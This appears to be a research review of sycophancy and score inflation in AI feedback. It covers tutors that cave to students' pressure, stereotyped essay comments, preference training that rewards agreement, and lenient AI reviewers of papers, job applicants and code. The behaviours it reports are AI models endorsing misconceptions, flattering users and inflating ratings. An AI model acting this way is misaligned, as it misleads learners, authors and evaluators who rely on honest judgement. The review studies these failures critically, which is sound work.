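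Without a hint, accuracy ranged from 68% for GPT-4.1-nano, the smallest model, to 84% for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Mentioning the right answer raised nano's accuracy by up to 14.7 percentage points, and mentioning only wrong answers lowered it by up to 15. The total swing was about 30 points for nano but 8 for GPT-4o. GPT-4.1 was more easily swayed than GPT-4o, even though it is newer.

In 18.8% of cases, Nano switched to an option the student had mentioned. GPT-4.1 did so in 6.2% and GPT-4o in 4.4%. Some of these switches corrected a wrong answer. The models switched to an unmentioned option in only 1.7 to 2.8% of cases, so random variation probably explains little of the pattern.

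On a quiz team, it makes sense to treat a teammate's guess as evidence. But a student who asks a chatbot to check an answer needs a judgement that doesn't depend on the student's guess. Arvin worries that chatbots influenced by students' guesses will speed up learning for students who already know a lot and reinforce the mistakes of those who don't.

The models had to reply with a single letter, so they could not work through the problem first. All five date from 2024 or 2025. Current models that reason before answering may be harder to sway.

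### Arguing with a correction

Students can also push back after a chatbot has corrected them. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, built a benchmark called EduFrameTrap to test how AI tutors respond. It contains 360 misconceptions from maths, physics, economics, chemistry, biology and computer science. A simulated student states a misconception, then presses for agreement after the tutor replies. The tutor fails if its second reply endorses the misconception or substantially blurs the correction, but it can be kind or cautious in correcting the student and still pass.

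The student applies pressure by using advanced jargon that doesn't fit the lesson (such as relativity to defend a mistake in basic mechanics), appealing to authority ("my notes say I'm right"), or pleading to be spared embarrassment ("please don't tell me I'm wrong"). The table gives the percentage of second replies that failed, out of 4,529 in total.

| Pressure | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
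| Misplaced jargon | 7.7 | 17.9 |
| Appeal to authority | 16.8 | 15.3 |
| Plea to save face | 18.1 | 8.9 |
| All | 14.2 | 14.0 |

The overall rates were almost identical, but the two tutors had different weaknesses, which also varied by subject. GPT-5.2 gave in to 28.6% of pleas in economics, and Claude gave in to jargon in 30.2% of the chemistry cases that used it. GPT-5.2's failure rate barely depended on how confidently the student stated the misconception. Claude gave in to jargon most often when the student sounded least sure, in 27% of cases.

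Failures are hard to count because a gentle correction can look much like giving in politely. GPT-5.2 and Claude both judged every second reply. GPT-5.2 found no failures among its own replies and 120 overall, while Claude found 634. Kasneci and Kasneci then reviewed the 530 replies the judges disagreed on and counted 520 as failures. They also checked 98 replies the judges had agreed on and found 10 failures that both had missed. If that proportion held for all such replies, the overall failure rate would be about 23% instead of 14%. This estimate is rough because the sample was small and the reviewers had designed the benchmark.

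Every dialogue included pressure, and only the tutor's second reply counted, so some failures may be mistakes the tutor would have made without pressure. The differences in failures between jargon, authority and pleas are better evidence that pressure matters, because the misconceptions were the same in each case.

Kasneci and Kasneci accept two objections: that deferring to a teacher's notes can be sensible because courses differ in their conventions, and that blunt correction can discourage students. They reply that a tutor can be tactful, or follow a course's notation, without endorsing a false belief. *Why AI Tutors Need Corrective Courage* (2026), a summary from their group at the Technical University of Munich, treats the 14% as a warning to heed before schools adopt such tutors. It leaves the effects on learning to future research.

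### Describing the student

Feedback can change depending on how the student is described, even when the student says nothing. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) had four LLMs, all now old (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and two versions of Llama), comment on 600 persuasive essays by eighth-graders (about age 13). Some requests gave no information about the writer, while others added a sentence such as "The student is unmotivated to succeed in this class" or stated the student's race, gender or learning needs.

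Tan and colleagues looked for words that appeared more often in comments for students described one way than for students described another way. Comments for students described as Black used "great", "excellent" and "powerful" more often than comments for students described as white, and "unclear", "evidence" and "claim" less often. The researchers conclude that, for identical essays, students described as Black, Hispanic, Asian, female, unmotivated or learning-disabled got more praise and less constructive criticism than their counterparts.

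Other labels made the feedback harsher or narrower. Students described as low achievers got short, disapproving comments about errors, while those described as high achievers got more praise and more suggestions for developing their ideas. When students were described as English learners, the models focused on spelling and grammar and commented less on the argument.

To measure these shifts, the researchers picked the 20 words most typical of each description and calculated what share of the comments they made up. Describing a student as unmotivated raised the share of "unmotivated" words from 5.8% to about 10.1%, and describing a student as Black raised the share of "Black" words from 1.0% to about 2.9%. Some of this increase comes from the method, because the researchers chose the words from the same comments they then measured. They also did not count how many of an essay's faults each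 comment mentioned, so the evidence of withheld criticism comes from the word lists and their own reading of the comments.

Mei Tan told The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, that the models "are picking up on the biases that humans exhibit". Tan and colleagues cite research showing that teachers, especially white teachers, sometimes overpraise minority students and hold back criticism for fear of appearing racist. LLMs could have learned the same habit from human writing.

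Teachers are unlikely to type a student's race into a chatbot, but learning platforms often store such details and could pass them to one. A model might also guess them. But when Tan and colleagues gave only names associated with a race or gender, the effects were smaller and less consistent.

Other studies also find that feedback can depend on how the learner is described, but they disagree on the direction of the change. Delikoura and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Warr in which ChatGPT 3.5 gave identical writing different scores when the request mentioned race, social class or type of school. *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* (Du, Borchers and Cukurova, 2025) tested six models on 600 essays, either swapping gendered words in the essay or stating the writer's gender. Swapping words changed the feedback from all six models, and the change was larger when male words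 became female than the reverse. Stating the writer's gender changed the feedback only from the GPT and Llama models.

Du and colleagues found that feedback was more controlling when cues suggested the student was female, and more supportive of the student's own choices when cues suggested the student was male. In *Marked Pedagogies*, by contrast, comments for girls were more affectionate and more often used tentative words such as "consider" and "may". Gender seems to affect the feedback, but it is not clear that either sex gets kinder feedback.

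Tan and colleagues write that adapting feedback to students is "not inherently undesirable" and may be better than ignoring their differences. They object to adaptation that follows stereotypes and that neither teachers nor students can see. This distinction seems reasonable. A student with a learning disability may benefit from feedback in simpler sentences, but not from feedback that leaves out the main weakness of their argument. Checking whether every student hears about the same important faults would be a better test of fairness than checking for identical wording.

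### Why training may reward agreement

The main suspected cause is training on human approval. People compare two replies to the same message and choose the one they prefer. A separate preference model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot then learns to write replies that this model scores highly. If people tend to prefer replies that agree with them, the chatbot will learn to agree.

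Sharma and colleagues are usually cited for this explanation, though they credit earlier writers with suspecting it. They analysed 15,000 pairs of replies from a dataset that Anthropic had used in training. Matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which reply people preferred. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. People also favoured truthful replies.

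They also tested the preference model used to train Claude 2 on 266 popular misconceptions. The model scored a persuasive reply that endorsed the misconception above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake above the endorsement, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the endorsement higher 45% of the time.

Approval training can't fully explain the sycophancy, because Claude 2 was already sycophantic when that training began, although its feedback became more so during it. Sharma and colleagues infer that earlier training, on ordinary text and example answers, probably contributed. Selecting replies with the preference model even reduced some other forms of sycophancy.

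The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI finished releasing in ChatGPT on April 25, 2025 and began withdrawing three days later. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, called the update "overly flattering or agreeable" and blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. A fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

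Users in a small trial liked OpenAI's update. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage and released the update anyway. User ratings are a poor safeguard against flattery, because flattery can earn good ratings. The case is weaker evidence about what caused the sycophancy, because the update changed several things at once and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment.

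Newer research suggests people reward agreement less than the simple explanation implies. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human preferences, including the one Sharma and colleagues had used. In each collection, the two replies being compared were most often equally agreeable. When they differed, people more often preferred the more agreeable reply, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The margin was often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

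There were exceptions. When users made mistaken claims about morals or relationships, the margin was 23.4 points in votes from an open website where people compare chatbots, but −2.3 points in a collection from five countries designed to capture diverse values. Whether people reward flattery with approval therefore seems to depend on who they are and what they are asked to judge.

Developers also use AI judges in training, which may make models somewhat more likely to agree with users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with scoring rules that emphasised values they expected to encourage sycophancy, such as supportiveness and empathy. It agreed inappropriately 3 percentage points more often than a model trained with rules that played down those values.

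The effect was larger after training, when placing a matching user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points across 14 models. The profiles described invented people, and the questions were designed to invite sycophancy, so the effect on real students may differ. But an AI tutor that remembers its students could become more agreeable without anyone intending it. OpenAI also saw ChatGPT's memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that this happened broadly.

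## How lenient AI reviewers are in research, hiring and staff appraisal

AI reviewers have usually given weak research papers much higher scores than human reviewers have, although two of the newest models tested did not. In staff appraisal, one model was lenient when given only a general impression and accurate when given performance data. AI code reviewers approved many faulty changes in one test and rejected a lot of working code in another. None of these studies followed the scientists, applicants or employees to see how the ratings affected them.

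### Scientific papers

Peer review is a good place to look for leniency because the same papers have both AI and human scores. Most studies use the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine learning conference that publishes its reviews, even for papers it rejects. Each paper usually gets three or four reviews with scores of up to 10, and a score of 6 or more favours acceptance.

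Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, analysed more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from ICLR and two similar conferences. They also had GPT-4o write complete reviews of 540 papers submitted to ICLR in 2025. Its scores averaged 1.6 points above the human reviewers' for papers without detectable AI help and 2.2 points above for papers with it. Nearly all of its scores fell between 6 and 7, regardless of the paper's quality. In a separate sample of accepted papers, the gap was only about 0.7 points, so weaker papers received most of the inflation.

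Real reviewers who used AI were much less generous than GPT-4o on its own. Sharma, Joachims and Dean used word frequencies to estimate how much of each published review an LLM had written, and counted a review as AI-assisted if the share was above 15%. When a paper had both kinds of review, the AI-assisted ones scored it about a quarter of a point higher. The researchers then set aside one human review per paper as a measure of quality and compared the rest. Where that review rated a paper 3 or lower, AI-assisted reviews scored the paper 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than the others did. For medium and good papers, the scores were about the same.

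Regression to the mean can't explain that gap, because the comparison left out the review used to sort the papers. But reviewers who use AI may be busier or less expert than those who don't, and might have been kinder to weak papers even without it.

In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-5-mini on 1,441 papers from the ICLR 2023 and NeurIPS 2022 conferences. They told it to be critical and gave it a reference paper for each possible score, but its scores still averaged 6.86, compared with 5.70 for the human reviewers. ICLR papers with a human average of 3.5 got 2.48 points more from the model, while those with an average of 7.5 got 0.34 less. Regression to the mean exaggerates this contrast between weak and strong papers, because the same human scores were used to group the papers and to compare against the model's scores. It doesn't affect the overall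 gap of 1.16 points.

Zhu and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini scored 479 of 500 rejected papers as good enough to accept. However, they set the threshold for acceptance at 5, because 95% of the papers in the lowest accepted category had average human scores above that. Many of the rejected papers would probably pass such a low threshold on their human scores too.

In a smaller comparison, *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026) had three models review 50 drafts submitted to ICLR 2026. The models read the same drafts as the human reviewers, which matters because authors revise their papers after review, leaving less to criticise. The table shows the average scores.

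| Reviewer | Rejected papers | Accepted papers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 3.65 | 5.18 | +1.53 |
| GPT-5 | 6.41 | 7.29 | +0.87 |
| Qwen3 | 7.86 | 7.95 | +0.09 |
| Llama 4 | 8.03 | 8.00 | −0.03 |

GPT-5's scores were inflated but still informative, correlating at 0.62 with the human averages. The open models Qwen3 and Llama 4 gave nearly every paper an 8, so their scores were close to useless. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) reports similar results for two other models, whose scores averaged between 7.0 and 7.2 for clear rejections, borderline papers and clear acceptances. Human reviewers gave these groups 3.4, 5.4 and 6.8.

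GPT-5 scored papers highly even though it found plenty to criticise. Fichtl and colleagues used another LLM to break each review into separate points, and found a median of 36 in GPT-5's reviews and 11 in the human ones. GPT-5 raised 46% of the concerns that the human reviews treated as essential. Allowing for length, it covered about as many of the human reviewers' criticisms as another human reviewer did. An author who looks only at GPT-5's score therefore gets inflated feedback, but working through the comments gives them something much closer to a human review, though more than seven times as long.

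### Newer models and other instructions

*How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) tested more recent models on 300 papers from ICLR 2026. A third were rejected, a third were accepted as posters, and a third were accepted as "orals", the small group that the conference picks for talks. The table gives the median score for each group.

| Reviewer | Rejected | Poster | Oral |
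|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 4 | 5.33 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 8 | 8 |

GPT-5.4 and Claude showed no reliable leniency towards posters or rejected papers, and they were stricter than the human reviewers on orals. Gemini was more generous than the humans to all three groups and gave 16 of the 100 rejected papers an 8. None of the models reliably separated orals from posters, so scores were still somewhat compressed at the top, even from models that were no longer lenient.

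The models were strict towards orals even though they had probably read improved versions of those papers. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez removed the conference's decision from the files, which suggests that the files dated from after the review. Their results don't prove that AI reviewers in general have become stricter, since earlier studies used different instructions as well as different models.

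An AI reviewer's instructions alone can keep its scores low. *Beyond Imitation* describes a review system, AgentReview, whose scores mostly fell between 4 and 6. This is probably because its instructions forbid a score of 7 or more before the authors have replied to the reviews, unless the paper is exceptional. A low average from such a system is therefore weak evidence of how well it judges papers.

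How lenient a model is also depends on the task. GPT-4o was lenient when it had to find a paper's faults itself, but strict when Sharma, Joachims and Dean gave it the human reviews of 230 papers and asked whether to accept each one. It recommended accepting 44 of the 107 papers that the conference had accepted, and none of the others.

### Papers that AI reviewers undervalue

A reviewer can be too generous on average and still be unfair to some authors. In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) simulated a conference with 100 human-written ICLR papers and 100 AI-written papers on the same topics. An AI reviewer built on the model DeepSeek-R1 gave the AI-written papers an average score of 6.21 and the human-written ones 5.94. With a pass mark of 6, it accepted 78% of the AI-written papers and 49% of the human-written ones.

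To save time, Li and colleagues had the model predict the results of the experiments in the AI-written papers instead of running them, so the reviewer was rewarding papers with invented findings. People who compared the 15 pairs with the largest score gaps preferred the human paper 57% of the time and the AI paper 33% of the time. Those pairs are a small, extreme sample in which scoring errors are especially likely, so they are weak evidence of how people would judge a typical pair.

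Li and colleagues then had an LLM revise the low-scoring papers in response to the AI reviews and resubmit them, up to five times. Every AI-written paper passed after at most two revisions, but 5% of the human papers never did. Low-scoring human papers more often dealt with risks, bias or other limitations of AI, and human papers with more negative words in the abstract tended to score lower. The evidence that the reviewer undervalued the papers that never passed is thin, because there were only a handful of them and ICLR's own reviewers had given them middling scores of about 5, although the conference accepted one.

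These results seem to conflict with those of Sharma, Joachims and Dean, who found no reliable favouritism towards AI-assisted papers after allowing for quality. But they studied real papers written with some AI help, whereas the results above come from papers written entirely by AI. In their raw data, AI-assisted reviews seemed to favour AI-assisted papers because more of those papers were weak, and such reviews were more lenient towards weak papers in general. Style may still affect scores, since the average rose from 5.69 to 5.94 when Li and colleagues had an LLM reword 40% of the text of human papers without changing the content.

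### Chief executives, job applicants and workers

Human managers are lenient too. Rilke and Sliwka (2026), in *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, collected rating distributions from earlier studies of companies that rate staff on five levels. Managers rarely used the bottom two levels and put most employees in the middle or one level above it. Rilke and Sliwka then ran three experiments, with progressively clearer standards, to test whether GPT-5-mini gave similar ratings.

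Rilke and Sliwka first gave the model the name of each chief executive in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, and asked it to rate their performance in 2024 on a scale from "unsatisfactory" to "outstanding". About 60% got the middle rating, "meets expectations", and almost nobody got the lowest. Those ratings could be fair, since few people who lead such companies may be unsatisfactory, so the researchers also asked the model to sort the executives into fifths, where by definition 20% belong in each. It put 0.2% in the bottom fifth and 3.4% in the next. On a scale from 1 for the bottom fifth to 5 for the top, the average rating was 3.57, when correct sorting would have given 3.

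Part of this may be the same pull towards the average as in Golman and Bhatia's model of a manager with limited information. But that pull alone would thin out the top and bottom fifths equally and leave the average at 3, so it could explain the compression but not the leniency. Rilke and Sliwka suggest that the model picked up a positive slant from its training texts, because people tend to write favourably about business leaders, but they did not test this.

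In the second experiment, GPT-5-mini wrote short applications for three entry-level jobs, aiming each at one of five quality levels, and a separate copy of the model rated them without access to the intended level. On the ordinary scale, applications that should have got a 1 mostly got a 2 or 3, and those that should have got a 2 mostly got a 3 or 4. Ratings of the strong applications were more accurate, so the weakest work gained most, as in peer review. Some of the apparent leniency may come from the writing stage, though, since an application meant to be terrible may have turned out merely poor.

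The third experiment had an objective standard. It reused data from an earlier study in which online workers typed out the text in hard-to-read images, on ten pages of ten images each. Raters saw a worker's result on one randomly chosen page and had to estimate the percentage correct over all ten. They also knew that workers averaged 42.5% with an SD of 15.5. The model got the same information as the human raters, and its ratings closely followed this formula:

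rating = 20.2 + 0.525 × (percentage correct on the page)

A worker who got 3 out of 10 on the page received a rating of about 36, and one who got 8 out of 10 received about 62. A worker whose page score was the average, 42.5%, received 42.5, so the ratings were not lenient. They were spread more narrowly than the scores, but a narrow spread is not always a fault, and here it was justified. One page is a noisy sample of the ten, partly because the time limit varied from page to page, and the model's ratings almost matched the best possible prediction that Rilke and Sliwka calculated from the data.

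When nothing depended on the rating, the human raters were not lenient on average either. They gave an average page about 43, by Rilke and Sliwka's figures. When they knew that the rating would determine the worker's bonus, they gave 9.7 points more, worth about 19 cents to the worker. GPT-5-mini's ratings did not change when it got the same information about the bonus. Its ratings were closer to the truth than the human ones by about 9 points without the bonus and 13 with it. Much of that advantage came from consistency, because different people rated the same result very differently.

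### Why standards and side-by-side rating matter

Performance data alone did not remove the bias. When Rilke and Sliwka asked the model to rate the same typing results on the vague scale, it put 56.5% of the workers at "meets expectations". When they asked it to sort the workers into fifths, both the bunching and the leniency disappeared, even though it rated each worker separately. The model needed a definition of each rating, the person's results and everyone else's results. For the chief executives, it had only the definitions. Many real appraisals are probably closer to that case, because they rest on a manager's general impression.

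Rating people side by side gives the model some of the comparison it otherwise lacks. Earlier research found that human ratings become more varied and more accurate this way, so Rilke and Sliwka had the model rate executives and applications in groups of three and five. The ratings spread out in both cases, but the average rose in one and fell in the other.

| | Change in average rating, groups of five compared with one at a time |
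|---|---|
| Executives, ordinary scale | +0.21 |
| Executives, fifths | +0.11 |
| Applications, ordinary scale | −0.27 |
| Applications, fifths | −0.49 |

Comparing executives mostly produced more high ratings, and even in groups of five the model put only 0.8% in the bottom fifth. Comparing applications corrected some of the leniency. When the model sorted applications into fifths in groups of five, it put roughly 20% at each level. IZA@LISER's *AI as the evaluator* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes the model as still reluctant to use the bottom level for applications, but that isn't true of this condition.

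Rilke and Sliwka propose that comparison counteracts whichever bias is stronger, which was bunching for the executives and leniency for the applications. This explanation fits both results, but they developed it after seeing them. A simpler possibility is that the model could compare the full text of five applications and identify the weaker ones, whereas a list of five executives' names added little information about any of them.

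In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested four LLMs on 210 résumés for 14 jobs, with known differences in qualifications. When the models compared two résumés, the order in which they saw them significantly affected their choice. Numerical scores generally distinguished better-qualified from less-qualified candidates more reliably than a simple pass or fail. The study measured how well the models told candidates apart, so it doesn't show whether the scores were too high overall.

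The choice of model can also change an applicant's score. In *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), GPT-5.1 gave résumés higher average scores for content, structure and language than GPT-5.2 or o3. The researchers used such LLM ratings in place of recruiters' judgements to test other screening models. A screening tool that agreed with GPT-5.1 would look accurate in such a test even if both were too generous.

### Code review

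In programming, reviewers approve or reject changes to code, and researchers can check their decisions by running tests. AI now often writes the changes and reviews them. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) identified 2.8 million AI-written changes on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found that 248,641 of them had an AI review. The study measured how much and how quickly the reviewers commented, but not whether their approvals were right. Two other audits from 2026 did check the approvals, and their results conflict.

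In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 AI-written fixes for Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites. All the fixes had passed the usual tests, but stricter tests and a recheck of every label identified 55 as faulty and 35 as correct. Each model reviewed every fix at three effort settings, which control how much work it does before answering.

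| Model | Effort | Faulty fixes approved | Correct fixes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | Low | 67% | 6% |
| | Medium | 47% | 6% |
| | High | 45% | 6% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Low | 65% | 6% |
| | Medium | 60% | 9% |
| | High | 49% | 9% |
| Haiku 5.5 | Low | 78% | 6% |
| | Medium | 64% | 20% |
| | High | 51% | 11% |

Even the best setting approved 45% of the faulty fixes. These faults were hard to catch, because the sample included only fixes that had passed the usual tests. Shen and colleagues estimate that about a sixth of all Django fixes that pass those tests are faulty. A programmer who accepted every fix that passed would be right 83% of the time, compared with 91% for one who accepted only those that Opus approved at high effort.

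Some of the approvals may not have been mistakes. For 32 of the 55 faulty fixes, the original problem report may not have required what the stricter test checked, and it clearly required it for only 6. Two of the three researchers also work for Trust My Bot, which makes software that relies on AI code review, although these results are unfavorable to such review.

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, found that AI code reviewers were too strict rather than too lenient. They asked five older or smaller models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, whether correct and faulty versions of more than 700 short programs did what their descriptions required. On one standard set of problems, the models approved 2 to 17% of the faulty programs but rejected 26 to 57% of the correct ones. When GPT-4o also had to explain its verdict and propose a fix, it rejected 73% of the correct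 programs in that set. Across all the sets and models, in nearly half of their explanations for rejecting correct programs, the models claimed a flaw in the program's logic, often without giving an example that anyone could check.

The tasks differed in ways that could account for much of this. Jin and Chen's models judged short programs without running them, and asking a model to propose a fix may encourage it to find something to fix. Shen and colleagues' reviewers could run tests on a full project and were told to reject a change only for an unmet requirement or a defect that mattered. The same models approved fewer faulty fixes when they worked harder, so their wrongful approvals probably came more from missed faults than from flattery, though the feedback is still inflated for a programmer who trusts it.

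## What meta-analyses say about feedback and praise

Feedback improves performance on average, but a large minority of feedback interventions have made it worse. Praise adds little, and feedback seems to help most when it explains what went wrong and how to fix it, which inflated feedback can leave out. This evidence about learners is indirect because none of the averages below separates deserved praise from undeserved praise.

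### How a meta-analysis pools studies

A meta-analysis puts the results of different studies on the same scale by expressing each one in standard deviations (SD). If students with feedback average 66 on a test, students without it average 60 and the SD is 15, the effect is 6/15, or 0.4 SD.

The researchers then average the effects, giving more weight to precise studies. In the simplest method, a study's weight is 1 divided by its variance, which reflects how far chance could have moved its result. Suppose a small study finds an effect of 0.8 with a variance of 0.08, and a large one finds 0.2 with a variance of 0.02. Their weights are 12.5 and 50, so the pooled effect is 0.32, closer to the large study's result.

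That method assumes that both studies are estimating the same true effect, which is hard to believe if one is about handstands and the other about French verbs. A random-effects model allows the true effect to differ between studies. It adds an estimate of those differences to every study's variance, which makes the weights more equal. Adding 0.10 in this example changes the weights to about 5.6 and 8.3 and the pooled effect to 0.44. The result is an average of many different true effects, so a teacher can't use it to predict what one particular kind of feedback will do.

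To find out why effects differ, researchers group the studies by some feature, such as whether the feedback included praise, and compare the average effects. But praise wasn't assigned to studies at random, so if the studies with praise also involved younger pupils or harder tasks, those could explain the difference instead.

### Feedback that lowers performance

Kluger and DeNisi (1996), in *The effects of feedback interventions on performance*, pooled 607 effects based on 23,663 observations. Feedback raised performance by 0.41 SD on average, or about 6 marks on a test with an SD of 15, but more than a third of the interventions lowered it. Neither chance nor the feedback's "sign" (whether it was favourable or unfavourable) could explain so much variation.

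Hattie and Timperley give slightly different figures for the same meta-analysis (470 effects, 32% of them negative, with an average of 0.38). They also list average effects for feedback with and without certain features, some of which appear below.

| Feature | Average effect with it | Average effect without it |
|---|---|---|
| Praise about the task | 0.09 | 0.34 |
| Designed to discourage | −0.14 | 0.33 |
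| High threat to self-esteem (compared with low) | 0.08 | 0.47 |
| Shows change since earlier attempts | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| Comes from a computer | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| Very complex task (compared with simple) | 0.03 | 0.55 |

Feedback with praise had an effect of 0.09, about a quarter of the 0.34 for feedback without it. Hattie and Timperley describe this as "no praise" having a greater impact than praise, but "no praise" here means feedback that contains no praise, not the absence of feedback. Because 0.09 is above zero, feedback with praise still did slightly better than no feedback. These figures suggest that praise is a weak form of feedback, but they don't show that it does harm.

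Feedback of all kinds had almost no average effect on very complex tasks (bottom row). The essays, research papers and large programs that people bring to chatbots are complex tasks. If accurate feedback does little on such work, learners may also lose less when feedback is inflated. But an average near zero could hide large gains and large losses.

### Closing the gap

Kluger and DeNisi proposed a theory to explain why feedback so often backfires. People compare what the feedback tells them with a standard, such as the grade they hope for. If they notice a gap, they want to get rid of it, so they may try harder, lower the standard, reject the feedback or give up on the goal. Only trying harder is likely to improve the work. Hattie and Timperley quote Kluger and DeNisi's conditions for trying harder: the goal is clear, the person is strongly committed to it, and they believe they will eventually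 succeed.

Attention is limited, so people respond mainly to the gap feedback brings to mind. Kluger and DeNisi arrange these gaps in three levels. The lowest concerns the details of doing the task, the next concerns doing the task well, and the highest concerns the self, such as whether one is clever or respected. "Your second paragraph needs evidence" keeps attention on the task, while "You're a natural writer" and "I expected better from you" both move it to the self. The theory predicts that feedback becomes less effective as attention moves towards the self, because people start managing how they feel or look instead of working on the task.

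This would explain why praise and threats to self-esteem, which seem like opposites, are both associated with small effects. It also fits the larger effect of feedback from computers, since a program that marks answers right or wrong gives people little reason to worry about being judged. But the programs in a 1996 meta-analysis were very different from a chatbot that calls an essay thoughtful and its writer talented, so modern AI feedback may work more like a teacher's in this respect.

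Kluger and DeNisi tested the theory on the same studies whose puzzling results it was meant to explain. The theory's fit with those studies is therefore weaker evidence than a correct prediction about new experiments would be.

### If inflated feedback hides the gap

The theory is about feedback in general, but it has fairly clear implications for inflated feedback. Suppose a student wants 7 out of 10 and has written an essay that deserves 6. An accurate mark shows a gap of 1 point, small enough to be worth closing, while a mark of 7.75 shows no gap. The student may then stop or decide to aim for a 9, but the inflated mark doesn't prompt the work that was needed to reach 7.

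The prediction is less clear for a weak student. Suppose a student aiming for a 7 writes an essay that deserves a 2, and the marker gives it a 6. The student sees a gap of 1 point instead of 5. Seeing the full gap might lead the student to aim lower or give up, so the inflated mark could keep them trying. But they will probably make only the changes they think a 1-point gap requires, perhaps correcting the spelling and adding a quotation, when the argument needs rebuilding.

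The gap that inflated feedback hides also shows up when someone else marks the work. A student who has heard for months that their essays are nearly good enough may get a 2 in the final exam, with no time left to improve. They are then more likely to reject the result or give up the subject. None of this applies to people who know their marks are inflated and adjust for it, as the essay writers in Benoît and colleagues' experiment seemed to do.

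Inflated feedback probably harms learners most when they are confident in a wrong answer. Hattie and Timperley cite work by Kulhavy and Stock, who argued that feedback corrects errors best when people expected to be right, because they spend longer studying the mistake. People who were unsure of a wrong answer largely ignore the feedback and need more teaching. Inflated feedback on a confident mistake removes the surprise that would have made the learner look again.

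Whether inflated feedback does harm should therefore depend on the size of the true gap, whether the learner believes the feedback and whether an accurate assessment arrives in time. An average effect of "favourable feedback" would combine these cases, which may be one reason the sign of the feedback explained so little in the meta-analysis.

### More information, larger effects

In *The Power of Feedback Revisited*, Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie (2020) reanalyzed the individual studies behind the meta-analyses in Hattie's earlier work. They found usable data in 435 studies, with 994 effects and about 61,000 people. Feedback had an average effect size of 0.55, which fell to 0.48 when they removed 35 extreme results. Hattie and Timperley's earlier figure of 0.79 was an average of meta-analyses, some of which probably included the same studies.

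Some of the extreme results came from a review of music as a reward in education, which listed effects of up to 11.98 standard deviations. Wisniewski and colleagues couldn't work out how its author had calculated them, and the author didn't reply when they asked.

They then sorted the feedback by how much information it contained. Rewards and punishments contained the least. Corrective feedback told learners whether they were right and usually gave the correct answer. High-information feedback did this and also helped learners monitor their own attention, emotions or motivation while they worked.

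| Type of feedback | Number of effects | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward or punishment | 39 | 0.24 | 0.06 to 0.43 |
| Corrective | 238 | 0.46 | 0.39 to 0.55 |
| High-information | 42 | 0.99 | 0.82 to 1.15 |

On a test with a standard deviation of 15, these effects equal about 4, 7 and 15 marks. The intervals for corrective and high-information feedback are far apart, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Information may not explain all of it, though, because helping students monitor their own work takes time, and some of the benefit could come from the extra teaching. Wisniewski and colleagues classified the studies from their abstracts, and the three types cover only about a third of the effects. Even within the high-information group, the effects varied much more than chance would explain.

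The averages are probably somewhat too high. Studies with a control group had an average effect of 0.42, compared with 0.63 for those that only tested the same people before and after. Journal articles averaged 0.49 and dissertations 0.36, which suggests that disappointing results were less likely to appear in journals. The research is also old, with half of the effects dating from 1985 or earlier.

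Feedback had a smaller effect on motivation (0.33) than on cognitive outcomes such as test scores (0.51). About a fifth of the effects on motivation were negative, and 86% of the interventions that produced them were rewards or punishments that gave learners little information. This is some evidence against the idea that praise motivates learners enough to make up for its lack of content. But the category combines pleasant and unpleasant feedback, so it doesn't show the effect of praise alone.

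Wisniewski and colleagues didn't sort feedback by accuracy, which is different from how much information it contains. A reply can explain five real faults in detail and still give too high a mark. If feedback works because of the information it contains, omitting faults and compressing marks into a narrow range should do more harm than using a friendly tone or raising every mark by the same amount, since the first two remove information.

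### Praise for the person and praise for the work

Hattie and Timperley put the average effect of praise on achievement at 0.14, based on 11 meta-analyses covering 388 studies. Wilkinson found an effect of 0.12 in a separate meta-analysis of teachers' praise. For comparison, the typical influence on achievement in Hattie's database had an effect of 0.40.

Hattie and Timperley attribute much of praise's small effect size, 0.14, to praise aimed at the person, such as "You are a great student", which gives the learner nothing to act on. Praise for effort or method can help more because the student learns which actions to repeat. Hattie and Timperley suspect that the meta-analyses often did not separate the two, so 0.14 may be too low for specific praise and too high for empty compliments.

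Praise may also weaken the useful feedback around it. Hattie and Timperley describe a 1988 experiment by Ruth Butler in which students learned from comments alone, but not from marks, praise, or comments with marks. Many AI tools give comments, marks and praise in one reply. If Butler's result applies to these tools, adding an encouraging score to good comments could make students learn less from them, even if the score is accurate.

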